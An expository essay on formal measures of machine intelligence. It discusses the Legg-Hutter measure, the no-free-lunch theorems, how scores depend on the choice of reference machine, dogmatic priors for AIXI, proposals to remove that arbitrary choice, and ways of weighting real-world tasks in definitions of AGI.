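The advantage can be substantial when a program learns from examples. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) first prove that, with simplicity weights, some algorithm does better than chance when only a fixed number of labels are missing from a large enough set. The algorithm predicts 1 if every label in its training data is 1. This works because the function that always gives 1 keeps at least a certain weight however many inputs there are, while the weights of functions that break the pattern at the end shrink towards zero. With any other training data, the algorithm does no worse than guessing. They call this result "extremely weak".

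Their second result is much stronger. It concerns an algorithm that always picks the simplest function that fits the training data. If n is the number of inputs, θ the small fraction with known labels and K the complexity of the true function in bits, the algorithm's error rate on the other inputs is at most about

2K/(nθ)

For ten million inputs, 1% of them labelled, and a true function of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 2%. It leaves out some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at 100 to 500 bits each, and assumes that the inputs have a simple description.

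The training examples also have to be varied enough. Suppose each of the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111 is labeled with its first digit. If the algorithm is trained only on the first eight, every label is 0, so it will probably predict 0 for the other eight and get them all wrong. Choosing the examples by coin toss avoids this. No computer can run the algorithm exactly, although ordinary compression programs can approximate the complexity of a function.

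Search is harder because the maximum of a simple function can be hard to find. A function with a single 1 among a million 0s takes few bits to describe, but a searcher who finds only 0s gets no clue to where the 1 is. Everitt and colleagues use such functions to prove that the expected number of queries needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the search method. Any free lunch therefore reduces the expected number of queries by at most a constant factor.

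Suppose functions with a single 1, with all positions equally likely, have a combined weight of 1/1,000, and an algorithm solves every other problem in one query. Its average over all problems is then about 500 queries with a million points and about 500,000 with a billion. This is about a thousandth of the average for the single-1 functions alone, but it grows at the same rate.

The constants in the proofs may be much smaller than 1/1,000. For a search program of 100 bits, Everitt and colleagues put the constant at around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the guaranteed minimum would fall below one query even for a search space of 10³⁰ points. The theorem therefore rules out some kinds of efficient search in the long run but places little limit on search in problems of practical size. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a more general no-free-lunch theorem might limit the scores of all computable agents,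 but knew of none.

### Computability, cost and reward

Kolmogorov complexity, like Solomonoff induction, is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test, and they compare theirs to the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Statisticians can check for many regularities but not all of them, and nobody concludes that the definition is wrong. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, a regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. Similarly, a tester could try an agent in a large sample of environments, and researchers have since built computable approximations of the measure. This is a good defence of the definition, but nobody can say what a person or an existing AI system would score, so nobody can yet use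 the formula to show that any machine is superintelligent.

The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent that needs a billion years to choose each action gets the same score as one that chooses the same actions instantly, because the environment waits for each action. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Pei Wang, among others, include limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They also accept an agent that looks up every answer in an impossibly large table, as long as it performs well. The measure does give higher scores to agents that learn from fewer observations, since slow learners miss rewards. But speed and cost also matter for most practical purposes; a correct diagnosis, for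 example, is of little use to a patient if it takes a year.

Other critics object that people have goals of many kinds and don't simply collect rewards. Legg and Hutter answer that a fixed desire for reward can serve any goal, because the environment can reward anything. They concede that rewards don't come directly from the universe. The pain of touching something hot, for example, comes from the body's interpretation of what happened. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets events and rewards the agent, but they include this system in the environment to keep the formula simple. The agent can't have complete control over the goal system, because it could then give itself the maximum reward all the time, much as people can with drugs. If an environment does let the agent tamper with its rewards, the formula counts the result as success.

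*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that AIXI can do without rewards. It gives AIXI a utility function, which assigns a value to each whole history, so the environment produces only observations. The utility function has to be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists, which means that events in the distant future can change the value only slightly. For example, if continuity is dropped, an agent might be allowed to press a button once, with a later press always better and never pressing worth nothing. No policy is then best, because whenever the agent plans to press the button, it would do better to wait one more round. A measure of intelligence based on utility functions would also need a weight for each function, just as Legg and Hutter's measure needs a weight for each environment.

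## Why does the score depend on an arbitrary reference machine?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives each environment μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on a chosen reference machine. Any universal Turing machine will do, and nothing in the formula favors one over another. The choice makes little difference to prediction in the long run, but it can reverse a comparison between agents, and it can lower the score of AIXI, which is supposed to be at the top of the scale, almost to zero.

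### The invariance theorem

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same on all the usual universal machines. For any two such machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the invariance theorem to the programming languages LISP and Python. Any Python program will run in LISP with a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. The shortest LISP program for x is therefore longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected that complexity estimates on "reasonable" machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

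Such a constant matters little to a predictor over a long sequence. Solomonoff induction makes at most 100 mistakes on a sequence that a 100-bit program generates. If c is 300, the shortest program for the same sequence on the other machine has at most 400 bits, so the limit rises to 400 mistakes, even if the sequence is a billion bits long. For sequences that involve chance, *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives a similar limit on the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, which depends on the complexity of the true distribution.

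The choice of machine matters at the start. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. The machine's influence fades as the data accumulate, but Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, adds that a bad enough choice can make the limit on errors as large as you like. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists generally treat the choice as largely insignificant because the theorems they prove hold for every universal machine.

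Rankings of agents don't have this property. Lengthening an environment's program by up to c bits can divide the environment's weight by up to 2ᶜ. In the earlier example with three environments, agent C succeeds only in the first and agent D only in the other two. Suppose a second reference machine needs 12 bits instead of 5 for the first environment, and 7 instead of 10 for the second.

| | First machine | Second machine |
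|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 (C succeeds) | 5 bits | 12 bits |
| Environment 2 (D succeeds) | 10 bits | 7 bits |
| Environment 3 (D succeeds) | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Score of C | 0.03125 | 0.00024 |
| Score of D | 0.00098 | 0.00781 |

No program length has changed by more than seven bits, but C's score falls from 32 times D's to a thirty-second of it.

By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine can't raise or lower an agent's score by more than a factor of 2ᶜ. The ranking of two agents therefore can't reverse if one scores more than 2²ᶜ times as much as the other. But scores can't differ by that much unless c is small, because one computable environment gives every agent the full reward whatever it does. If that environment has a 20-bit program, every agent scores at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, and no agent scores more than 1. The guarantee can then apply only if c is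 less than 10 bits, and Kolmogorov had hundreds of bits in mind.

Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation partly to avoid the cultural bias of human intelligence tests. In 2007 they conceded that they had "not entirely removed the problem", because the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. They expected that switching between two simple machines would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents. They also thought that natural choices of machine would rarely change the ranking of their simple learners, but they proved neither claim.

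### A machine that tests only chess

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Bill Hibbard proved that for any environment, some universal machine makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment.

Suppose the environment is chess against a fixed opponent. Hibbard's construction starts from an ordinary universal machine and changes how it reads programs. If the program is the single digit 1, the new machine runs the chess environment. If the program starts with between one and seven 0s followed by a 1, the machine runs forever and produces nothing. If it starts with eight 0s, the machine runs the rest of the program as the old machine would.

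The new machine is still universal, because every old program works with eight 0s in front. But chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2. The shortest program for every other environment is eight bits longer, so its weight is 1/256 of what it was. The old weights added up to at most 1, so all the other environments together now weigh at most 1/256, or about 0.004. An agent's score is half its performance at chess plus at most 0.004. If Deep Blue wins nearly all the available reward against this opponent, it scores nearly 1/2. An agent that can learn everything except chess, and always loses at chess, scores at most 0.004.

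Hibbard concluded that the measure is unbiased only if the choice of machine is restricted. In an extended version of the paper, Hibbard (2008) also noted that another agent could outscore AIXI on a machine that gives a large weight to an environment favouring that agent. Someone could build such an environment by tabulating AIXI's possible behaviour in the first n rounds, then giving AIXI no reward and the other agent full reward in those rounds.

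### How to give AIXI a score of 0.01

Leike and Hutter turned this idea into a short proof in 2015. Their results are for universal priors, weightings that give every computable environment some positive weight. Each reference machine defines one. Each round's reward lies between 0 and 1, and discounting scales the total to equal 1 when every reward is 1.

The proof uses the fact that a universal prior remains universal if you multiply all its weights by 0.01 and then add 0.99 to the weight of a single computable environment. Every environment still has some weight, and the total is still at most 1.

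Suppose that AIXI, using the old prior, goes left on its first move. Consider an environment in which going left first brings a reward of 0 in every round forever, and any other first move brings a reward of 1 in every round forever. AIXI itself is uncomputable, but this environment is easy to compute, because its program only has to contain the name of one action. Give it the extra weight of 0.99. AIXI's score under the new prior is

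0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (its old score) ≤ 0.01

and the score of any policy with a different first move is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (its old score) ≥ 0.99

A policy that goes right first scores at least 0.99 whatever it does afterward, even if it repeats the same action forever. No policy with a definite first move scores between 0.01 and 0.99, although one that tosses a coin between left and right scores about 0.5. Leike and Hutter prove the same for any margin ε in place of 0.01, so AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to 0 while the best score is arbitrarily close to 1.

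AIXI does badly here because its prior differs from the test's. If it used the test's prior, it would go right and get the highest possible score. But AIXI's own prior also includes the opposite environment, where only going left is rewarded. The test's prior overwhelmingly favours the environment that rewards going right, and AIXI has no information about this before its first move.

### The dogmatic prior

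AIXI can also do badly because of its own prior. For any computable policy, such as "always play the first slot machine", Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above ε. They call it the dogmatic prior.

The new prior puts most of its weight on an environment that punishes disobedience. While the agent follows the chosen policy, this environment behaves exactly as expected under the original prior. After the first disobedient action, it never gives any reward again. The remaining weight is on the original mixture of environments, which has no such punishment. With ε = 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99% to the punishing environment. It therefore values any disobedient action at no more than 0.0099, even if that action would earn the full reward without the punishment. AIXI obeys if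 the expected reward from obeying is more than 0.01. If that reward drops to 0.01 or below, AIXI may try something else.

Suppose that the first slot machine pays 0.2 per round, the second pays 0.9, and no threat exists. A single pull on the second machine would reveal this, but AIXI never tries it. As long as AIXI obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can reduce the 99%, and it keeps collecting 0.2 per round.

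Leike and Hutter give another example in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. If the chosen policy gets every third bit right, so does a dogmatic AIXI, whereas tossing a coin would get half right. Solomonoff induction, by contrast, predicts well in the long run on any universal machine. It sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so its hypotheses are continually tested against new data, including the ones it initially favoured. An agent's actions partly determine what it observes, so it can permanently avoid the observation that would correct it. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but not necessarily the rewards that other actions would have brought.

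The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of AIXI's general tendency to explore too little. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau that covers every universal prior. AIXI eventually rates its current strategy as good enough and stops exploring. If the environment later changes to make the neglected action better, AIXI does not detect the change, and in Orseau's example its value is 1/2 below the best possible from then on.

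More exploration can overcome a bad prior. An agent called BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold slowly falls. Under some conditions on discounting, its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. Leike and Hutter are not satisfied with this standard. BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer make any difference, since every action is then optimal. Later exploration also doesn't restore the intelligence score. In the environment that punishes going left, an agent that goes left first gets nothing, however much it explores afterwards.

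### What the score still tells us

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI almost as unintelligent as possible on a given Legg-Hutter scale. An agent that minimises its expected reward gets the lowest score. No computer can run that agent exactly, but a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to its score by storing its first actions in a table, since later rewards count for very little. Leike and Hutter choose such a policy and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for it. The resulting AIXI scores within any chosen margin of the minimum, which is slightly above zero because some environments reward every agent.

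Conversely, any computable policy can score within any chosen margin of the maximum under the right prior. Leike and Hutter's example is "do nothing". If the prior assigns a weight of 0.99 to an environment that gives full reward as long as the agent does nothing, and zero forever once it acts, then "do nothing" scores at least 0.99 (no policy can score more than 1). The same construction works for any computable policy.

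A prior can even give every policy the same score. Leike and Hutter prove this for agents that care only about a fixed number of rounds, say 1,000, and have two buttons to press. Their modified reference machine starts by reading 1,000 random bits, one for each round, and swaps the buttons in every round whose bit is 1. The agent can't know whether the buttons are swapped, so its choices don't affect its expected reward. All policies are therefore equal, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, even though the prior still gives every computable environment positive weight. The result requires an unusual machine, on which every program is longer than 1,000 bits, and it no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

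The thesis adds a case in which changing the reference machine doesn't change its outputs. AIXItl is a computable approximation of AIXI that follows a program only if it can prove that the program doesn't overestimate its expected reward. Leike modifies the reference machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the modified machine gives the same outputs as the original. But Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't rule out the impossible value, and it never approves a program or acts.

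AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever the reference machine, but when all computable environments count, so is every other policy, including "do nothing". Leike and Hutter's proof of this also implies that rankings depend on the reference machine. If system A matches or beats system B on translation, accounting and driving, no weighting of those three tasks can put B ahead. Neither policy can dominate the other like this across all computable environments if the two ever choose differently after the same history while reward is still available. One computable environment reproduces that history and then rewards only the first policy's choice, and another rewards only the second's. A reference machine that puts nearly all the prior weight on one of these environments gives the higher score to the policy rewarded there. The same applies when comparing a person with an AI system, so however capable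 the system is, some reference machine gives the person the higher score.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "highly subjective" and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine. This is mathematically correct for the formula with the machine left unspecified, but once someone fixes the machine, every agent has a definite score.

### Do ordinary machines disagree?

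Each of these theorems shows that, for a given agent or policy, there is some reference machine with the stated effect. In each case the machine is designed to disadvantage or favour that particular agent or policy. The proof about AIXI's first move requires knowing that move, and Hibbard's machine has a special one-bit instruction for chess. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the dogmatic prior and the button-swapping prior unnatural. The theorems don't show that two machines chosen for ordinary reasons, such as versions of LISP and Python, would rank real agents differently.

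They also don't show that such machines would agree. The example of agents C and D needed a change of only seven bits, and an interpreter for a practical language is much longer. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) expected ordinary machines to favour different kinds of environment. A machine like LISP has short programs for environments built from lists, so it gives those environments more weight. One like Prolog, a language based on logical rules, favours environments with a logical structure. The fastest way to raise an agent's score would be to improve its performance in whichever kind the machine favours.

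Legg and Veness tested this on a small scale using BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random values. They generated environments by writing random BF programs, with shorter ones more likely, and ran several learning agents in them. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps per round, and about 90% finished within that limit. The first bit of each program determined whether all its rewards were reversed, so an agent acting at random scored zero on average.

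The agents ranked in a sensible order, and small changes to the BF machine left that order broadly the same. This is some evidence for what Legg and Hutter expected in 2007. But variants of one tiny language are much more alike than LISP and Prolog are, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that a single reference machine is only one data point. The agents were also fairly simple learning algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ranking of more capable systems would depend on the machine.

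## Can the arbitrary choice of machine be removed?

The arbitrary choice of reference machine would matter less if we had a good reason to prefer one machine over the others, or if all reasonable machines ranked agents in the same order. Researchers have looked for both, and some have tried to do without a machine altogether. The most recent proposal, from Ebtekar and colleagues, keeps the machine but measures the length of a program relative to the information an observer already has. None of these ideas removes the choice, though several limit the harm a bad choice can do.

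### A random walk over machines

Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) starts from an extreme example, a string s that records a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than a million bits, so random input produces s with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the machine can be modified so that the input 0 makes it print s, while any input that starts with 1 makes it run the rest as the original would. The modified machine is still universal, but on random input it prints s half the time. Most people would call the original machine natural and the modified one rigged, and Müller wanted a mathematical reason for that judgement.

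His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The rigged machine needs one extra bit to imitate the original, but the original needs all of s to imitate the rigged one. Suppose a machine receives random bits one at a time and, after each bit, turns into whatever machine it now imitates, avoiding any bit that would lead to a non-universal machine. If in the long run this random walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights, and a weighted average over all machines would no longer depend on any one of them.

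Müller proved that the walk never settles down in this way. He constructed a series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mₙ reads n bits. If all n bits are 0, Mₙ turns into an ordinary machine. Otherwise it turns into Mₙ₊₁. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, 1/8 at M₃ and so on, so a walk that starts at M₁ has about a 29% chance of never leaving. Because the walk can continue through new machines for ever, no machine keeps a positive share of the walk's time.

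The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, a particular string of bits resets every machine in the set to the same universal machine, but someone has to choose the string and the machine. He also showed that no such set can be uniquely natural. Swapping two outputs on every machine in a working set, so that each prints s where it used to print a million zeros and vice versa, gives a new set that works just as well. The new set makes s simple if the original made the zeros simple.

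Müller compares this to renaming. A physicist who uses strings to describe the particles in a box of gas has to decide whether to list positions or velocities first, and in what format, and the decision affects which states count as simple. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on the choice of machine must fail. He doesn't prove this in general, but the argument is convincing for any method based only on how machines imitate one another, because renaming doesn't change that. Young adds that if some class of machines is better suited to induction, it can't allow arbitrary weights on its members.

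### Short translations

A more modest approach is to accept only machines that an agreed reference machine can imitate with a short program. Leike and Hutter also consider the reverse requirement, that the accepted machine can imitate the reference machine this way. Müller's rigged machine meets the reverse requirement, since it can imitate the reference machine with a one-bit program, but it fails the original one because the reference machine needs a program of about a million bits to imitate it.

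Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on both lengths for two of their own bad machines. One swaps an agent's buttons at random for m rounds. The other makes AIXI dogmatic about a policy π unless π's expected reward falls to ε or below. In the table, U is the ordinary machine and K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U imitates itself.

| Bad machine | Extra bits to run U on it | Extra bits to run it on U |
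|---|---|---|
| Swaps buttons for m rounds | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic about π | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |

If m is 1,000, the first limit for the button-swapping machine is 1,000 bits, so a strict rule could exclude it. The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude. Its first limit is only 7 bits when ε is 0.01 and 20 bits when ε is one in a million. Its second limit depends mainly on how complicated the policy is. "Do nothing" and "always play the first slot machine" take very few bits to describe, so a machine dogmatic about either one can be almost as simple as an ordinary machine.

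The requirement is still useful because it excludes machines that favour one elaborate policy or environment. But somebody has to choose the reference machine first, so the requirement only pushes the problem back a step, as Leike and Hutter admit. If the dogmatic machine were the reference, it would meet the requirement without any translation.

### Equal weight for reward and punishment

In Legg and Veness's test, each environment is as likely as the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. Alexander and Hutter showed in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity produce a matching symmetry in Legg-Hutter scores.

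Symmetry gives any agent that ignores its rewards a score of zero, the middle of the scale, because the agent gains in each environment exactly what it loses in the mirror image. An agent that does nothing therefore can't score near the top, although it does on some of Leike and Hutter's machines.

But a symmetric machine can favour one agent over another. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 in the first round whatever the agent does, and then gives 1 for "left" and −1 for "right" in every later round. Its mirror image gives −1 in the first round, then −1 for "left" and 1 for "right". A machine can put 99% of the weight on this pair, divided equally, and still be symmetric. An agent that goes left after an initial reward and right after an initial penalty then scores close to the maximum, and an agent that does the opposite scores close to the minimum. Swapping "left" and "right" in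 both environments reverses the ranking. An agent that keeps learning from later rewards does well either way, so symmetry at least prevents this kind of rigging from hurting a good learner much.

### The Algorithmic IQ test

Even if mathematics can't single out a machine, ordinary machines might give similar results in practice. Legg and Veness began to examine this with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test, which uses random programs in the language BF. Because short programs are already more likely to be sampled, the score is an agent's average reward, on a scale from −100 to 100. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest.

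| Agent | Method |
|---|---|
| Random | Acts at random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Also adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by modelling the environment and simulating possible futures |

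Legg and Veness got similar results with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, with the order of observation and reward reversed in the machine's output, and with more computing time. MC-AIXI's score also rose consistently as they let it simulate more futures before each move.

In shorter trials, however, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Trial length therefore affected the order more than any of the changes to the machine did. Almost 40% of the programs were also very short, with ten symbols or fewer. A better check would repeat the test on a different kind of machine, and Legg and Veness suggest a three-register machine from an older test, the C-test.

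Legg and Veness also describe an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that shows how much the choice of environments can matter. The experiment used small, partly random environments with three, six or nine states, rather than a universal machine. People did no better in them than a simple Q-learning program. They suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. A test on which people do no better than Q-learning leaves out most of what people are good at, even if it is fair to both.

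Legg and Veness expected very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine if they could first practise on samples from the test. The later work on dogmatic priors casts doubt on this, because an AIXI that expects any departure from its policy to end in ruin won't experiment during practice either. They also suggested a reference machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in life. Such a machine would be much harder to build, and its designers would have to decide what the world is like.

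### Measures that need no machine

Judging agents only by their long-run performance removes the dependence on the machine, but BayesExp meets such a standard only through reckless exploration. No agent can meet the stricter standard that requires the shortfall from optimal performance itself, not just its average over time, to shrink to zero in every computable environment.

Leike and Hutter mention a narrower class of environments in which an agent like AIXI does meet the stricter standard without extra exploration. In these environments the agent can see the full current state and can always return to any earlier one, so no mistake is permanent. The agent also has to look further and further ahead as time passes. Few real tasks allow every mistake to be undone. For example, a pilot who tries an unfamiliar switch during a landing may crash.

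Another option is to keep only the conclusions that hold on every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* does for prediction. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, Solomonoff induction gives a high probability to another 1 whichever machine it uses. But this rule leaves no rankings of agents, because if two agents ever choose differently while there is still reward to win, a suitable choice of machine can reverse their ranking.

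Alexander's method compares two agents by counting each environment as a vote for the agent that does better in it. It doesn't use program lengths, so it needs no reference machine. But the result depends on the choice of a free ultrafilter. If each agent wins in infinitely many environments, some free ultrafilters rank the first agent higher and others the second, so the choice of ultrafilter is as arbitrary as the choice of machine.

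### Simplicity relative to what an observer knows

The choice of machine matters most when there is little data, so *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests putting existing knowledge in front of the data. Adding all of science makes even a short sequence very long, and the choice of machine then hardly affects the prediction.

Ebtekar and colleagues develop this idea by putting the knowledge in a separate store that programs can consult. They call everything available to an observer the observer's "information vantage point" and measure a program's length relative to it. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long when written out and shorter as a compressed file. A computer with internet access needs only a one-line command to download it, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

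Let q be the stored information and x the future data. The ideal predictor M^q assigns x the probability that a random program with access to q would produce it. If q includes a Python interpreter, a program can use Python by specifying the interpreter's location in q, so it matters much less whether the reference machine resembles Python or LISP.

Ebtekar and colleagues measure errors by log loss. A predictor loses 1 bit if it gave a probability of 50% to what happened, 2 bits if it gave 25%, and about 0.15 bits if it gave 90%. Let L be the total loss on x, and let μₚ be a rival predictor with code p. Their main theorem then implies that

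L(M^q, x) − L(μₚ, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c

The left side is the regret of M^q, the amount by which its loss exceeds the rival's. MI^q(p : x) is the number of bits by which p would shorten the description of x for someone who already has q, and the constant c depends only on the reference machine. A rival can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that the observer lacks, such as a list of next year's football results.

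A weaker bound allows a margin as large as the rival's whole description, given q. For a neural network, that could be billions of bits, because training starts from random numbers. But the random numbers carry no information about x, so they add almost nothing to MI^q(p : x). Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program can't create the missing information, even if it uses random numbers. On average, 1,000 bits of new code give an advantage of at most about 1,000 bits. If all of an engineer's knowledge is in q and her thinking is computable, she can't expect to write a short program that produces a much better predictor than M^q.

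The theorem assumes nothing about the world, so x can be any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer this kind of guarantee to ones that depend on how complicated the world is. An observer's information limits which predictors the observer could build, but not what can happen next.

### The choice that remains

The method still depends on the choice of reference machine. A machine with a finite store of information is another universal machine, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. They recommend agreeing on a basic machine that has short programs for the translations in their proofs, which keeps c small, because c could be enormous on a deliberately awkward machine.

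They have, however, given a better reason for the choice, because q depends on what the observer knows or can look up. That is largely a matter of fact, so nobody has to argue that one programming language is more natural than another. The proposal therefore makes the choice explicit but does not remove it.

This is reasonable for prediction, since a chemist and a historian should each use what they know. It is harder to build a measure of intelligence this way. If the weights depend on each agent's own information, agents with different information take different tests. If they depend on the examiner's information, the examiner's education helps determine which environments count as simple.

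How to use the stored information is another choice. Suppose an observer has seen a long run of 0s. If the run is treated as the beginning of the sequence, the probability that a 1 comes next falls towards zero as the run gets longer. If the run is instead kept in the store and prediction starts afresh, that probability never falls below some fixed positive level. The first method is better at limiting total loss over a lifetime, while the second limits the loss in each new episode.

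Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) predates this proposal, but some of its criticism applies to it. He doubts that simplicity contributes to the original theory's success. Solomonoff induction predicts well in the long run because every candidate has some positive weight, and it would do so even without a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues partly agree. They accept that any weighting can be described as a preference for simplicity, so they appeal to available information instead.

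Sterkenburg's other objection is harder for them to answer. A real system can only approximate the ideal predictor, but any computable predictor approximates the ideal on some machine, because one can design a universal machine that can run only that predictor within a given time limit. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable predictor until someone specifies the machine, and arguments for a particular machine look to Sterkenburg like arguments for a particular inductive bias. Sven Neth describes a similar problem in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). Ideal predictors on different machines come to agree as data accumulate, but no real system can compute them, and the approximations it can compute need not agree.

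Fixing q narrows the options but doesn't solve this problem. The regret bound holds for M^q, but an approximation may do much worse. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using M^q as a baseline for judging real systems, which seems reasonable.

### Predicting and acting

The bound also depends on log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. Suppose M^q instead has to predict each bit as 0 or 1, and an opponent always produces the other one. After 1,000 bits, M^q has made 1,000 mistakes. At least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" has made at most 500, although neither contains any information about the sequence. With log loss, the same opponent can add little to M^q's loss, because M^q can keep the probability it assigns to each bit close to 50%. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally and speculate that a modified bound may hold for other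 kinds of loss.

Actions are a greater difficulty because the theorem compares two predictors on the same data, and agents that act differently see different data. The dogmatic AIXI that never leaves the first slot machine has little regret as a predictor, since another predictor that saw the same rewards could hardly do better. But it gives up 0.7 in reward every round by not playing the second machine.

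Ebtekar and colleagues hope that models of agents based on M^q will help anticipate what future AI systems can do, but they prove no similar bound for actions. Legg and Hutter's formula scores agents by the rewards their actions bring, so Leike and Hutter's 2015 results still apply to it.

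## Which real-world tasks should count, and does the choice change who is ahead?

Legg and Hutter need a reference machine because their formula covers every environment a computer could simulate. A list of real tasks doesn't need one, but someone still has to choose the tasks and weight them. Definitions of general intelligence in machines choose and weight tasks in at least five ways, and a machine can be ahead of people by one definition and behind by another.

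### Five ways to set the weights

OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses the market to weight tasks but doesn't specify which market figure to use. Suppose a town has one surgeon and twenty cleaners, and the surgeon earns ten times as much as a cleaner. Cleaning counts twice as much as surgery if the weights follow total wages, and twenty times as much if they follow the number of workers. Either way, the definition leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, and useful tasks that nobody can yet do for pay. GDPval, a test of paid work that OpenAI published in 2025, is narrower. It draws on 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, and concentrates on work done at a computer.

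Dan Hendrycks and colleagues started from psychology instead. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that their 2025 definition rests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's test scores vary together. They chose ten abilities, including reasoning, memory, visual processing and speed, and gave each 10% of the total, so speed counts as much as reasoning. They deliberately left out motor skills. The theory may also miss mental abilities that every adult has to the same degree, because these produce no differences in scores for psychologists to analyse.

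Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what a system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the new situations are. The examiner states the scope and, in Chollet's formula, also chooses a weight for each task. If two systems reach the same standard at a new game, the one that needed ten games of practice is, by this definition, more intelligent than the one that needed ten thousand. Chollet measures learning rather than skill because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough training data. But this measure leaves out the value of the skill itself, and a hospital that needs someone to read X-rays has little reason to care how many the machine trained on.

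The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the weights an explicit part of the definition in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). Apart from time limits, his "pragmatic general intelligence" is

Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well policy π achieves the goal. If hospitals have a weight of 0.1 and diagnosis has a weight of 0.6 there, diagnosis in hospitals has a combined weight of 0.06. The definition doesn't exclude any environment or goal, so someone has to choose both sets of weights before a score can be calculated. Goertzel added a separate measure of breadth, because a system could otherwise score highly by mastering one heavily weighted task.

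Goldfeder and colleagues would count any task with utility, including important tasks that people can't do, such as reading a million medical records in a morning. A list of existing jobs would leave out such tasks. They don't define utility, so the weight given to each task depends on whose needs count. For example, a drug company and a village clinic would draw up very different lists.

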